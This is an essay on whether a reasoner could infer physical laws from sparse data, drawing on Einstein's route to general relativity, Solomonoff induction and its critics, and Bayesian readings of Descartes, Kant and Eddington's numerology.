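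In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory. It already described gravity using curved spacetime, but its field equations, which relate curvature to matter and energy, were wrong. Einstein knew that the equations kept their form in only some coordinate systems, which he considered a blemish. He then found an argument that no equations valid in all coordinates could be right. In 1914 he thought he had proved that his requirements led only to the *Entwurf* equations. Both arguments were mistaken, but he had taken them to show that the theory had to be right.

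Mercury's orbit gave Einstein a reason to doubt his *Entwurf* theory. The point where the orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly from one revolution to the next, and Newton's theory leaves about 43 arcseconds of this shift per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that the *Entwurf* theory explained only 18 of the 43. Einstein did not publish the result, and he kept the theory for two more years.

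According to Janssen and Renn, two calculations destroyed Einstein's confidence in his old equations in 1915. He wanted to treat the outward push that someone feels on a merry-go-round as a kind of gravity, so the equations had to hold for empty space as a rotating observer describes it. In September he found that they did not. In October he discovered an error in his 1914 proof. Neither discovery involved an observation, but in a letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that November, Einstein also listed among his reasons for giving up the old equations that they gave 18 arcseconds per century for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, whereas the new ones gave 43.

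The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described this detour in a comment on *Einstein's Speed*. Yudkowsky replied "Correction accepted" and added that Einstein was not even close to being a Bayesian superintelligence.

A weaker version of his claim still holds. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra shift since 1859, so Einstein needed no new observation. Until November 1915 he also expected the Sun to bend starlight by only half the true amount. He corrected that mistake without any observation, because the First World War broke out before a German expedition could photograph the eclipse of August 1914. Still, the figure for Mercury had pointed to a serious error for two years while Einstein's reasoning led him to believe that nothing was wrong.

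The detour is a problem for *Einstein's Arrogance* too. If anyone who can single out the right equations probably has enough evidence to be sure of them, Einstein should have been nearly sure in 1912. Instead he rejected them. Yudkowsky could plausibly answer that Einstein had the evidence but handled it badly, and that a better reasoner would have saved three years. But in March 1914 Einstein told Besso that he no longer doubted the *Entwurf* system, whether or not the eclipse observation succeeded. He was about as certain of the wrong theory then as he was of the right one in 1919, so his certainty is a poor guide to how much evidence he had.

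### Einstein's faith in mathematics

Einstein drew a stronger lesson from his success than Yudkowsky does. In a 1933 lecture at Oxford, he said that pure thought could grasp reality, as the ancients had dreamed, and that experience so far justified believing that nature realises "the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas" (quoted in Norton, *Einstein's Methods*). According to Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, the young Einstein had been hostile to this view, and came to it through general relativity, when he decided that neglecting mathematical simplicity had delayed him by three years.

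Janssen and Renn think Einstein misremembered, and they call his later claim that mathematics alone had led him to the equations "highly misleading". On their reading, he returned to the right equations in 1915 by changing one physical definition in the *Entwurf* theory and keeping most of the structure he had built around it. They admit that no document proves whether the physics or the mathematics came first. Either way, he needed the physics to show that the new equations conserved energy and momentum.

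Einstein relied on mathematical simplicity for the rest of his career. From the 1920s until his death in 1955, he looked for a unified field theory that would combine gravity and electromagnetism. One version made newspaper headlines in 1929, but he dropped it within about three years. No version succeeded. The physicist John Wheeler remarked that general relativity was for Einstein "only an outlying ridge" on the way to this goal (quoted in Begun 2015, *The New Atlantis*).

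Einstein's repeated failures in these decades are a problem for anyone who attributes general relativity to his exceptional ability to reason from little evidence. But they do not show that he had too little evidence to succeed. He paid little attention to the nuclear forces and did not build on quantum mechanics, so he may have failed because he ignored evidence that other physicists had.

### A lucky draw?

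Robin Hanson, an economist, raised a different doubt in a comment on *Einstein's Arrogance*. He argued that most theorists wrongly think they have the right theory, so Einstein "could have been a lucky draw from the same process". If so, we can't infer from his success that his method was reliable.

Luck can account for part of the success that Yudkowsky attributes to evidence. If a physicist starts with the same 100 million hypotheses and has 20 bits of evidence, about 100 candidates remain. If she picks one at random, she has about a 1 per cent chance of being right. If 100 physicists with the same evidence each pick a different candidate, one of them will be right, and we remember that physicist's name. With no evidence, it would take about 100 million physicists to produce one success.

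Yudkowsky made a similar point in reply to other comments. Physicists propose many wrong theories, he argued, but not quintillions for every right one. If even one proposed theory in eleven is right, physicists must have a great deal of evidence when they propose them. He replied to Hanson that Einstein had been "lucky" once before, with special relativity in 1905.

A field of 100 competitors can make up for fewer than seven missing bits out of 27, so the winner must have had most of the evidence. This answers the suggestion that Einstein was merely lucky. But those missing bits are the difference between a 1 per cent chance of being right and a slightly better than even one, so Hanson's objection still counts against the conclusion that Einstein was entitled to be almost certain.

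Yudkowsky also warned about selective memory in *Einstein's Speed*. Many people work on a puzzle, he wrote, but people mostly remember those who solved it first, often with the least evidence. This makes bold reasoning look more reliable than it is. He advised readers to use every available scrap of evidence unless experiments are too costly or dangerous, and ended the essay by telling them never to forget the famous cases "where attempted armchair reasoning lost".

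### Why nobody can give a success rate

One reader of *Einstein's Speed* asked what percentage of the scientists who tried Einstein's method turned out to be right, and suggested Aristotle, Marx and Freud as possible failures. Nobody has a good answer. Norton says that efforts to judge what physical theories must be like without relying on experience are "rarely successful", but he does not count them.

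The success rate depends on the reference class, the set of cases counted. It is close to zero if the class includes only people who claimed to know their laws with certainty, namely Descartes, Kant, Eddington and perhaps Milne. The record is much better if the class includes every theory that extended known laws into areas with few observations, such as general relativity, James Clerk Maxwell's prediction of electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, and Dirac's prediction of antimatter in 1931. This broader class also includes William Thomson's 1867 theory that atoms are tiny vortices in the ether, the invisible medium then supposed to carry light. British physicists admired that theory for its beauty and worked on it for about twenty years before losing faith in it.

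It is also unclear how to count the chosen cases. Descartes might count as one failure, or as six wrong rules and one right one. Einstein's unified theories might count as one long failure or a dozen short ones. "Success" needs a definition too, because Kant's laws of mechanics survive in revised form and most physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace general relativity.

The surviving record is also a biased sample. The success rate looks too high because most failed theories never became famous enough to enter anyone's count. It also looks too low, because when a theory succeeds, historians examine how its author reached it, find observations behind the reasoning, and stop calling it armchair physics. A fair count would classify each attempt by its method before anyone knew the result. By that standard, Einstein in 1914 and Eddington in 1930 look rather alike. Both were eminent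 physicists who extended well-tested theories by argument, and both were confident in results that were wrong.

### How much the failures prove

The failures are still evidence, even without an agreed success rate. The record here is only that attempts to establish deep laws from few observations have nearly always failed. It excludes general relativity because the laws Einstein started from already summarized a vast number of observations. Three views about whether anyone could infer such laws from sparse data are compared below, using probabilities invented for illustration. Each view starts with the same probability.

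| View | Probability of the record if the view is true | Probability before counting the record | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoner could do it | 0.95 | 33% | 49% |
| Only a reasoner far better than any human could do it | 0.90 | 33% | 46% |
| A clever human could do it | 0.10 | 33% | 5% |

The first number is below 1 because someone might succeed by a lucky guess. The second is slightly lower because, if a far better reasoner could do it, an exceptional human might occasionally manage it too.

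The record counts heavily against the third view, that human cleverness is enough. It is 9.5 times as probable on the first view as on the third, and 9 times as probable on the second, so each comparison gives more than three bits of evidence. The record barely favors the first view over the second, with a Bayes factor of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which is less than a tenth of a bit. Someone who began by thinking the second view three times as probable as the first would still think it about 2.8 times as probable.

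A critic might object that 0.90 is too high, because if a superintelligence could infer deep laws from sparse data, perhaps the best humans should have managed it fairly often. Lowering the number to 0.50 raises the Bayes factor between the first two views to 1.9, which is still less than one bit. The record would be much stronger evidence only if the best humans came close to the ability required, so that their failures made it doubtful that anyone could succeed. The critic would have to show this separately, because the number of failures does not show how close they came.

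More failures of the same kind would not add much evidence either. If ten independent failures each had a Bayes factor of 1.06, their combined Bayes factor would be about 1.8. The real failures were not even independent, since later thinkers read earlier ones and sometimes shared their assumptions.

A success would be more informative than a failure. With the numbers in the table, a clear success from sparse data would have a probability of 0.10 on the second view and 0.05 on the first, so it would double the odds in favour of the second. It therefore matters a lot whether general relativity belongs in the record.

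A list of failures therefore hardly favours the third premise of the historical argument, that the reasoners failed because they had too few observations, over the rival explanation that they were not good enough. Telling these explanations apart requires checking in each case whether the observations available at the time already favoured the right law over the wrong one.

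## How does Bayesian or Solomonoff induction differ from deriving physics by reason?

Judging whether the observations of a period already favoured one law over another requires a rule for how strongly data support a law. Yudkowsky's standard is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the early 1960s. It combines Bayes' rule with a way of assigning prior probabilities. The method starts from every hypothesis that a computer could run and uses the data to eliminate most of them, whereas Descartes started from a few supposed certainties.

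### Programs, weights and votes

The observations are a string of bits, as in a digital video, and the task is to predict how the string continues. A hypothesis is a program that writes out such a string. All the programs run on the same universal computer, one that can carry out any calculation given the right instructions.

Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and an 8-bit program has a weight of 1/256. A program's starting weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. As observations arrive, the method discards every program whose output contradicts them. It predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions, each in proportion to its program's weight.

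Suppose there were only four programs, and the observations so far were 0101:

| Program | Length | Output | Starting weight | Share of the vote after 0101 | Share after 01010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 00000000… | 1/8 | none | none |
| B | 5 bits | 01010101… | 1/32 | 73% | 80% |
| C | 7 bits | 01010101… | 1/128 | 18% | 20% |
| D | 8 bits | 01011111… | 1/256 | 9% | none |

Program A began with about three-quarters of the total weight, but the second bit eliminated it. After four bits, B and C predict a 0 and D predicts a 1, so the probability of a 0 is 91 per cent. If the next bit is a 0, D is eliminated too. B and C have the same output, so the ratio of their weights will stay at 4 to 1 whatever the data.

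The full method uses every possible program. Before any observations, the weight of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out any program that only adds unused bits to the end of a shorter one. The shortest programs contribute most to the sum, and the length of the shortest program that produces an object is its Kolmogorov complexity. After observing x, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

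Some hypotheses in physics give only probabilities. If such a hypothesis gave the observed bit a probability of 0.7, it keeps 0.7 of its weight under Bayes' rule. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg 2016) relies on a 2013 theorem that the voting programs and this Bayesian version describe the same family of predictors.

No algorithm can compute the probabilities in Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another bit and no general procedure can tell which ones. Even a rough approximation requires searching through an enormous number of programs.

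### How wrong the vote can be

Solomonoff induction has a guaranteed limit on its errors, which is easiest to see when the true process involves no chance. If the shortest program for the process has K bits, then less than half of the vote goes to the correct next bit at most K times, however long the sequence is. The total weight of the programs is at most 1 at the start, and each such error removes more than half of what remains. The total never falls below 2^−K, because the shortest program for the process has that weight and never contradicts the data.

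For processes that involve chance, the guarantee concerns the difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true probability:

expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

The total covers all predictions, and K is now the complexity of the true process, including its probabilities. Vitányi and Li (1999) give the bound in this form in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. With K = 500 bits, the bound is about 173. That would allow about 700 predictions to be off by 0.5, or about 17,000 to be off by 0.1, in an infinite sequence.

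*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 1999) calls this the key result that justifies using the method "for long sequences of low complexity". The bound is less helpful for short or complicated sequences, because it does not determine when the errors occur. For example, a process might produce a billion zeros and then switch to the binary digits of π. A short program describes the whole process, so the total error is small, but nearly all of it comes at the switch, without warning to someone who has seen only the zeros.

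The guarantee is also much weaker when a pattern fixes only some of the bits and leaves the others free. In the string 00 11 00 00 11, for instance, every second bit repeats the one before it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, explain that the errors on the predictable bits still tend to zero. But the bound on their total squared error grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern, while the ordinary bound grows only in proportion to that length. A law of motion also fixes only part of what a camera records. The ordinary bound still applies to the whole video if some computable process produces all of it, but then K has to cover that whole process.

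A weighted average of hypotheses can predict well even if no one has identified the right one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, count this in favour of the Bayesian approach. But it is a drawback for a claim about discovering general relativity, because a machine could predict falling apples almost perfectly forever without changing the relative odds it first gave Newton's and Einstein's theories.

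### From the laws to the pixels

The figure of 500 bits comes from a reader's comment on titotal's rebuttal of the apple passage. The reader attributed it to Yudkowsky as an estimate for the laws of physics. Another commenter guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, while pictures can supply a couple of megabytes. By these estimates, an ideal reasoner would have far more data than it needed.

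A third reader objected that most of a successful hypothesis would not be laws. To get from Newtonian gravity to a video, the machine must also infer that a camera is taking pictures and that the scene is on an Earth-sized planet with apples on it. The reader thought the rules connecting laws with observations, which the commenters called "bridge rules", would be much more complex than the laws themselves.

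The same reader pointed out that Solomonoff's prior penalises each bit of a hypothesis equally, whether it specifies a law or a rule linking the laws to the picture. A hypothesis can therefore make up for complicated laws with simpler linking rules. For example, a hypothesis whose fundamental objects are coloured dots on a flat grid doesn't need to describe a camera. The reader guessed that most of the probability would go to hypotheses with more complex laws than Newton's and simpler linking rules.

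The optimist replied that there might be a hundred or a thousand linking rules, each about as complex as Newtonian physics, and that they might fit into a few megabytes. A gigabyte of video might then be enough. The optimist also suggested that a machine could first build a rough model of the scene and then look for simple theories that would explain the model. Nobody in the exchange had measured any of these quantities. The optimist said that a serious estimate would require working out the complexity of the major physical theories, which would take too much effort to be worthwhile.

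Three uncompressed colour frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits. If the laws take 500 bits and everything else takes two megabytes, K is about 16 million, and the bound on the total squared error is about 5.5 million. A predictor that ignored the video and gave every bit a probability of 50 per cent would be off by at most 0.5 on each bit, so its total squared error could not exceed 22 million × 0.25, or about 5.5 million. That is about the same as the bound, which therefore guarantees nothing useful here.

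Solomonoff's method would do far better than the bound in practice, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and short programs can exploit this. But ordinary image compression exploits it too, without any theory of gravity. Vitányi and Li show that, with a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's, the most probable hypothesis is the one that minimises

length of the hypothesis + log₂(1 / probability of the data under the hypothesis)

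The second term is the number of bits needed to record what the hypothesis leaves unexplained. Adding a law of gravity reduces the total only if it shortens this record by more bits than the law takes to write, and recording the position of one apple in one more frame takes few bits.

The linking-rules objection is strongest against a machine that has seen only the three frames. A machine that had already watched a great deal of video would have worked out most of the linking rules and would not need to work them out again. Its position would then resemble Einstein's, because it would have a large body of old data and only the apple would be new.

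### Why this is not Descartes's method

The reply to the historical argument doesn't depend on three frames being enough. Solomonoff induction doesn't require anyone to accept a particular law in advance, and data can count against any law. Descartes gave his conservation rule a probability of 100 per cent, so he had to explain away any collision that seemed to violate it. In Solomonoff induction, the same rule is one hypothesis among many, and it would lose nearly all its weight if a small ball visibly moved a larger one even once. Eddington could raise his value for the inverse fine-structure constant from 136 to 137 with no apparent penalty, but in Solomonoff induction the extra step would make the program longer and so less probable.

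Yudkowsky's ideal is also only an upper limit, and failures by people far below it are poor evidence of how high that limit is. On this view, the fourth premise of the historical argument is wrong, because inference by weighing hypotheses does not rely on reasoning the way Descartes did.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the machine would have to deduce physics from first principles. But it covers only how data change the weights, and someone still has to set those weights before the data arrive.

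### A preference for simplicity

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys used falling bodies to show why any reasoner needs priors of this kind. Suppose that three frames, a tenth of a second apart, show that an apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres. If s is the distance in centimetres and t the time in seconds, both of these laws fit exactly:

s = 490t²

s = 490t² + 1,000 × t × (t − 0.1) × (t − 0.2)

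The extra term is zero at all three moments, but at 0.3 seconds the first law gives 44.1 centimetres and the second gives 50.1. Replacing 1,000 with any other number gives another law that fits. The Bayes factor between any two of these laws is 1, so only a prior can favour the simple one.

Priors that look neutral can make matters worse by preventing a reasoner from ever believing a general law. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a world with a million ravens, of which someone has seen 1,000, all black. One standard rule, which initially treats every proportion of black ravens as equally likely, then gives a probability of about 0.1 per cent that all ravens are black. With infinitely many ravens, the probability would be zero, whatever anyone observed.

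Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed a solution in 1921. They argued that the laws physicists consider can all be put in a single list, even if it is infinite, so each can have a probability above zero while the total remains 1. Simpler laws should have higher probabilities. Jeffreys later suggested measuring a law's complexity by adding up the order of its equation, its degree and the sizes of its whole-number coefficients. All the laws with a total of m would together have a probability of 2^−m. Solomonoff's prior does much the same with programs instead of equations.

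Some preference of this sort is unavoidable. At most a million hypotheses can each have a probability above one in a million, so nearly all the hypotheses in an infinite list must have lower probabilities. Probabilities therefore cannot keep rising as programs get longer. But this arithmetic does not determine which hypotheses should get the highest probabilities. Wrinch and Jeffreys treated the preference for simple laws as an unproved assumption that science needs.

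Sterkenburg argues that it is circular to justify a preference for simplicity by Solomonoff's error bound. Some writers have thought that because Solomonoff's predictors favour simple continuations of the data and are reliable, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. But any Bayesian predictor is reliable if the true process is one of the hypotheses to which it gives a positive prior. Solomonoff's predictors give a positive prior to all computable processes, so they are reliable on the assumption that the true process is computable. "We got out what we put in, after all", Sterkenburg writes. A Bayesian with any other countable list of hypotheses, simple or not, would have the same kind of guarantee for the processes on that list.

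### Which computer measures simplicity?

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a string of all zeros with a string of ten zeros followed by ones. The program for the first string is shorter in an ordinary programming language, but the program for the second is shorter on what he calls a "gruesome" computer, which has different basic operations. After seeing ten zeros, users of the two machines could make opposite predictions while both following Solomonoff's method correctly.

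The word "gruesome" alludes to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined an object as "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. The hypothesis that all emeralds are green seems simpler than the hypothesis that they are all grue only because our language has a short word for green.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice is less arbitrary in practice, because all programming languages are eventually translated into assembly language, the basic instructions of the processor. If someone invents a language in which a complicated string has a one-letter name, the translation must still spell out the string, so a short name alone doesn't make the string simple. However, engineers designed processors for the arithmetic that people find useful, and they could have chosen other basic instructions. According to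 Sterkenburg, Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective universal computer but eventually accepted that the choice is subjective and a way of putting in prior information.

In another thread under titotal's post, one commenter suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, to a superintelligence that knew curved geometry as well as we know flat geometry. Einstein's field equation fits on one line. Someone replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that anyone simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory, only a constant downward acceleration. The first commenter responded that Newton's law looks short because we take flat space for granted, and that the amount of code needed to solve an equation is a poor measure of the equation's simplicity.

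Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalise a simulation for running slowly, but the program has to print the data, so it must contain a method of solving the equation as well as the equation itself. How many bits that takes depends on what the computer has built in. Suppose, with invented lengths, that Newton's theory takes 300 bits on one computer and Einstein's takes 330. Newton's then starts with odds of about a billion to one in its favour. On another computer with curved geometry built in, Newton's might still take 300 bits but Einstein's only 280, which gives odds of about a million to one in favour of Einstein's. Three frames of an apple would hardly change the odds in either case.

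The usual defence is that the choice of computer matters less as data accumulate. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. If the translation takes 50 bits, the weights a theory gets on the two computers differ by a factor of at most about 2⁵⁰, and a moderate amount of evidence can make up for that. Neth accepts that nearly all such differences disappear in the long run, but notes that they can remain in the short run, and inference from sparse data is by definition a short-run problem. The defence also fails when two theories make the same predictions about everything the machine will observe.

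### Neth's dilemma

The long-run agreement holds only for the ideal version of Solomonoff induction, which no physical machine can use. Defenders reply that a machine could use a computable approximation, for instance by limiting how long it searches for short programs. Neth argues that they cannot then also appeal to long-run agreement, because different approximations need not converge.

His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, Putnam builds a sequence in which the next bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor and applying this rule. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Neth concludes that it must have given the whole sequence a probability of zero from the start.

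Every computable predictor therefore rules out some computable sequence in advance. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, in which case nothing ensures that they will ever agree. Further shared evidence might even drive them towards complete disagreement. A defender of Solomonoff induction must either keep the ideal, which nobody can use, or accept an approximation, whose built-in preferences might persist however much evidence it receives.

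One answer is that the machine's real probabilities are still the ideal ones, and the approximation is only a tool for estimating them. But Neth doubts that a physical system could have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense. Another answer is that nature is unlikely to produce the opposite of whatever one particular machine predicts, so these sequences matter little in practice. That is very plausible, and it suggests that the dilemma does not stop a machine from being an excellent physicist. But it is an assumption about the world, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

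Solomonoff's ideal predictor also has a fixed assumption, since it gives no separate weight to processes that no computer could imitate, even with a supply of random bits. Rathmanner and Hutter think this excludes very little, because scientists state their models as exact rules that a computer can follow. Sterkenburg finds little support for the idea that nature must be computable, but he offers a way to do without it. Any prediction method that people or machines can use must itself be computable, at least approximately. If so, Solomonoff's predictor will eventually do about as well as any usable method, whatever the world is like, though this doesn't guarantee that it will predict well.

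### Facts in place of a universal rule

In a LessWrong thread about Sterkenburg's paper, *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction*, one commenter was amazed that science made any progress before the mid-twentieth century without a rigorous theory of induction. Norton, whose work on Einstein is discussed above, published a material theory of induction in 2003 that would explain this progress. On his account, scientists never needed a universal rule, because facts about a particular subject justify the inferences they make in it.

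Norton gives the example of a chemist who finds that a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C. She can safely conclude that all samples do, but she cannot draw the same conclusion from a few samples of wax. The two inferences have the same form, but samples of a chemical element are generally alike in such properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton treats appeals to simplicity similarly. He thinks that where they work, they stand in for background facts that make certain kinds of law likely.

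If Norton is right, a machine that knows nothing else could justifiably infer very little from three frames, and a better formula for induction would not help. Einstein's reasoning fits this account well, since it relied mostly on facts about energy, light and falling bodies.

Critics answer that the chemist had to learn by induction that elements are uniform, and that this induction relied on further facts, which also had to be learned by induction, and so on without end. Norton replies that the facts of a mature science support one another and that none of them has to come first. This describes chemistry today reasonably well, but it is less clear how a reasoner with no facts could start. A Bayesian can also add Norton's facts to the data, so that a machine that had studied chemistry would treat bismuth and wax differently. Solomonoff's prior adds a starting point to Norton's theory, but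 Norton asks why anyone should trust it.

### Physics assumes that nature is unified

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell argues in *A Priori Conjectural Knowledge in Physics* (2011) that physics cannot avoid a starting point of this sort. In one of his examples, Newton's theory holds until midnight tonight, when gravity begins to follow an inverse cube law. In another, it fails only for pairs of solid gold spheres of a thousand tons each in otherwise empty space. There are endless "patchwork quilt" theories like these, and all of them fit the existing observations. Some fit better than the accepted theory, such as a version of Newton's theory with a special correction for Mercury.

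Physicists never take patchwork theories seriously, even when they fit the data better. Maxwell concludes that physicists persistently assume the universe has some underlying unity. He calls this assumption a priori because physicists do not accept it on the basis of evidence. But he thinks it is a conjecture that may be false, so he rejects the certainty that Descartes and Kant were looking for.

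Maxwell arranges such assumptions in levels. The top level is the claim that we can learn something about our surroundings, and the next is the claim that nature is not a wild patchwork. The lower levels are more specific ideas, such as the idea that everything consists of particles or fields, and physicists should expect to revise these often. Only the top two levels are a priori in his sense. He defends them mainly by arguing that accepting them can help the search for knowledge and can never harm it, and he concedes that his arguments are "rather weak".

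Solomonoff induction makes patchwork theories less probable but doesn't forbid them. If it takes 40 extra bits to specify the change at midnight, that theory starts about a trillion times less probable than Newton's. If gravity did change at midnight, a few hours of measurements could reverse the odds. A special correction for Mercury would be favored whenever it saved more bits in describing the planet's orbit than the correction itself required. Maxwell would have physicists keep looking for a unified explanation even then, so in this respect he is more of a rationalist than Solomonoff.

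Maxwell could reply that adding 40 bits for the midnight clause just expresses the assumption of unity as a number. On a computer whose basic language included terms like "grue", the clause might add no bits. Maxwell tries to avoid this dependence on language by judging what a theory claims about the world rather than how it is written. He counts a theory as unified if its laws are the same for all the phenomena it covers. But deciding whether two laws are "the same" also requires a choice of concepts, and someone who thought in terms like "grue" could choose differently.

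### How much rationalism remains

Solomonoff induction is not rationalist in the sense of deriving laws of physics by reason alone. But it does start from assumptions that no observation has supported. It assumes that some computable process produces the data, treats short programs as more likely to be right than long ones, and measures their length on one particular computer.

Of the three assumptions, only computability can't be corrected by evidence, as Descartes's principles couldn't. The other two set the starting odds, which evidence can change. Thirty bits of evidence for the right theory cancel a 30-bit bias towards the wrong one, so a rather poor prior need not prevent a machine with plenty of relevant data from finding the right theory. Descartes and Kant had no corresponding way to find out that their principles were wrong.

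The difference shrinks when the data are sparse. The fourth premise of the historical argument is that the machine would have to rely on reasoning as a priori physicists did. This is false in that the data could overturn any particular law the machine considered, but it is largely true of how the machine would rank theories that its data fail to separate. After three frames of a falling apple, the odds between Newton's theory and Einstein's would be almost exactly the prior odds set by the choice of computer.

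## Would a Bayesian with the same data have avoided the failures?

Someone who is certain of a principle gives its denial a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise that prior, because zero times any Bayes factor is still zero. Evidence can raise a very small prior. If the odds against a hypothesis are a million to one, and the result of each independent experiment is 100 times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, three experiments make the odds even and a fourth makes them 100 to 1 in favour.

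The statistician Dennis Lindley called the remedy Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Under the rule, only matters of logic get a probability of 0 or 100 per cent.

### Descartes's excuse

Descartes blamed air and softness when real collisions seemed to break his rules, which is what Bayes' rule prescribes for someone with his prior. Suppose he was certain that a small ball can never move a larger one at rest unless something disturbs the collision, and thought such a disturbance had a 10 per cent chance of occurring. If he then saw a small ball move a larger one at rest, he would have to raise the probability of a disturbance to 100 per cent, because his rule allows no other explanation. A machine with the same certainty would reach the same conclusion, even with unlimited computing power.

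The excuse does much worse if he is even slightly unsure of the rule. In *Evidence and Elimination*, Costa (2025) treats a theory and the excuses that protect it as one hypothesis, and asks how probable that hypothesis makes the data. Descartes's rule and excuse together are vague because they don't predict how fast the larger ball will move. The statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles uses dice to show why vagueness counts against a hypothesis. A roll of 5 has a probability of 1/6 on a six-sided die and 1/60 on a sixty-sided one, so it favours the six-sided die by ten to one.

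Suppose an observer can distinguish 20 speeds for the larger ball. Huygens's theory predicts one of them, while Descartes's package gives each a probability of 5 per cent. If the ball moves at the speed Huygens predicts, the Bayes factor is 20 in his favour. Three such results, from pairs of balls of different sizes, would give a combined factor of 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 if the disturbances are independent. Someone who began 99 per cent sure of Descartes's rule would then think Huygens's theory about 80 times more probable.

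### Kant's geometry

Kant's certainty about Euclid did less damage, because no measurement of his time counted against it. General relativity predicts that the angles of a triangle with 100-kilometre sides near the Earth's surface add up to within a ten-millionth of an arcsecond of 180 degrees. The best surveying instruments of the 1780s measured angles to about one arcsecond. The Bayes factor between flat space and very slightly curved space was therefore almost exactly 1.

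A Bayesian in 1781 who gave curved space a probability of 1 per cent would still have given it 1 per cent after studying every survey in Europe, because the surveys could not distinguish curved space from flat. Much later evidence could have changed this. About seven bits would have been enough to raise the probability above 50 per cent, and the eclipse of 1919 could have supplied some of them. Someone as certain as Kant that space is flat would have given curved space a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

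Kant's claim that gravity acts instantly was also a reasonable bet. In 1805, Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that gravity would have to travel at least seven million times as fast as light to fit the Moon's motion. His model of how a delay would affect the Moon was wrong, but a careful reader of his work would have become more confident in Kant's mistaken claim.

### What is a match with 137 worth?

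Eddington's formula matched the measurement to the nearest whole number. How strongly this match supports the formula depends on how many other formulas he could have chosen.

Suppose that, before anyone measured it, the inverse fine-structure constant was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. A correct formula is certain to match it, while a formula with no connection to physics has one chance in 1,000. A match therefore gives a Bayes factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits, in favor of the formula being correct.

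Now suppose there are 1,000 equally natural formulas, and a physicist thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that one of them is right. Each formula has a prior of 0.005 per cent, or odds of about 20,000 to 1 against. If one of them matches, the ten bits of evidence improve its odds to about 20 to 1 against, a probability of roughly 5 per cent. The physicist now has one candidate instead of a thousand, but no more reason than before to think that any such formula is right. With a million formulas, about a thousand would match by luck.

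In *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, the British statistician I. J. Good, who also wrote a well-known 1965 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines, developed a way to judge such cases. By physical numerology he meant proposing formulas for measured quantities without a good explanation of why they should hold. He did not intend the term as an insult. Johann Balmer, for example, found his formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen light decades before Niels Bohr explained it.

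Eddington's theory used a few whole numbers, which Good lists as 4, 6, 10, 16, 120, 136 and 256. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing any two of them gives about 120 formulas. Allowing 1 to be added or subtracted at the end, as in 137, triples that. If the result can apply to the constant or its square root, with or without a factor of 2π, there are more than 1,400. These formulas are not all equally natural, and Eddington had an argument for his choice, but he published 136 before he found his reason to add 1.

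Good allowed for formulas being more or less natural by ranking numbers and operations from simple to obscure, partly by how often they occurred in two physics articles and mostly by his own judgement. Higher ranks got higher probabilities. A formula's complexity is roughly the number of digits a theorist could expect to match just by choosing among formulas that elaborate. Good subtracted this from the number of digits the formula did match. He applied the method to the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, which experimenters had measured as 1,836.1527:

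| Formula | Value | Digits matched | Complexity in digits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenz, 1951: 6π⁵ | 1,836.12 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Eddington, 1946: ratio of the roots of 10x² − 136x + (137/136)^(5/6) = 0 | 1,836.34 | 4.0 | 7.5 | −3.5 |
| Good, 1960: 137² / (10 × 46/45) | 1,836.10 | 4.5 | 8.9 | −4.4 |

A score of −3.5 suggests odds of about 3,000 to 1 against a formula, and 0.9 suggests about 8 to 1 in favour. Eddington's equation gives a proton-to-electron mass ratio of about 1,848 if its last term is a plain 1. Changing that term to a fractional power of 137/136 brings the ratio close to the measured value, but makes the formula much more complicated.

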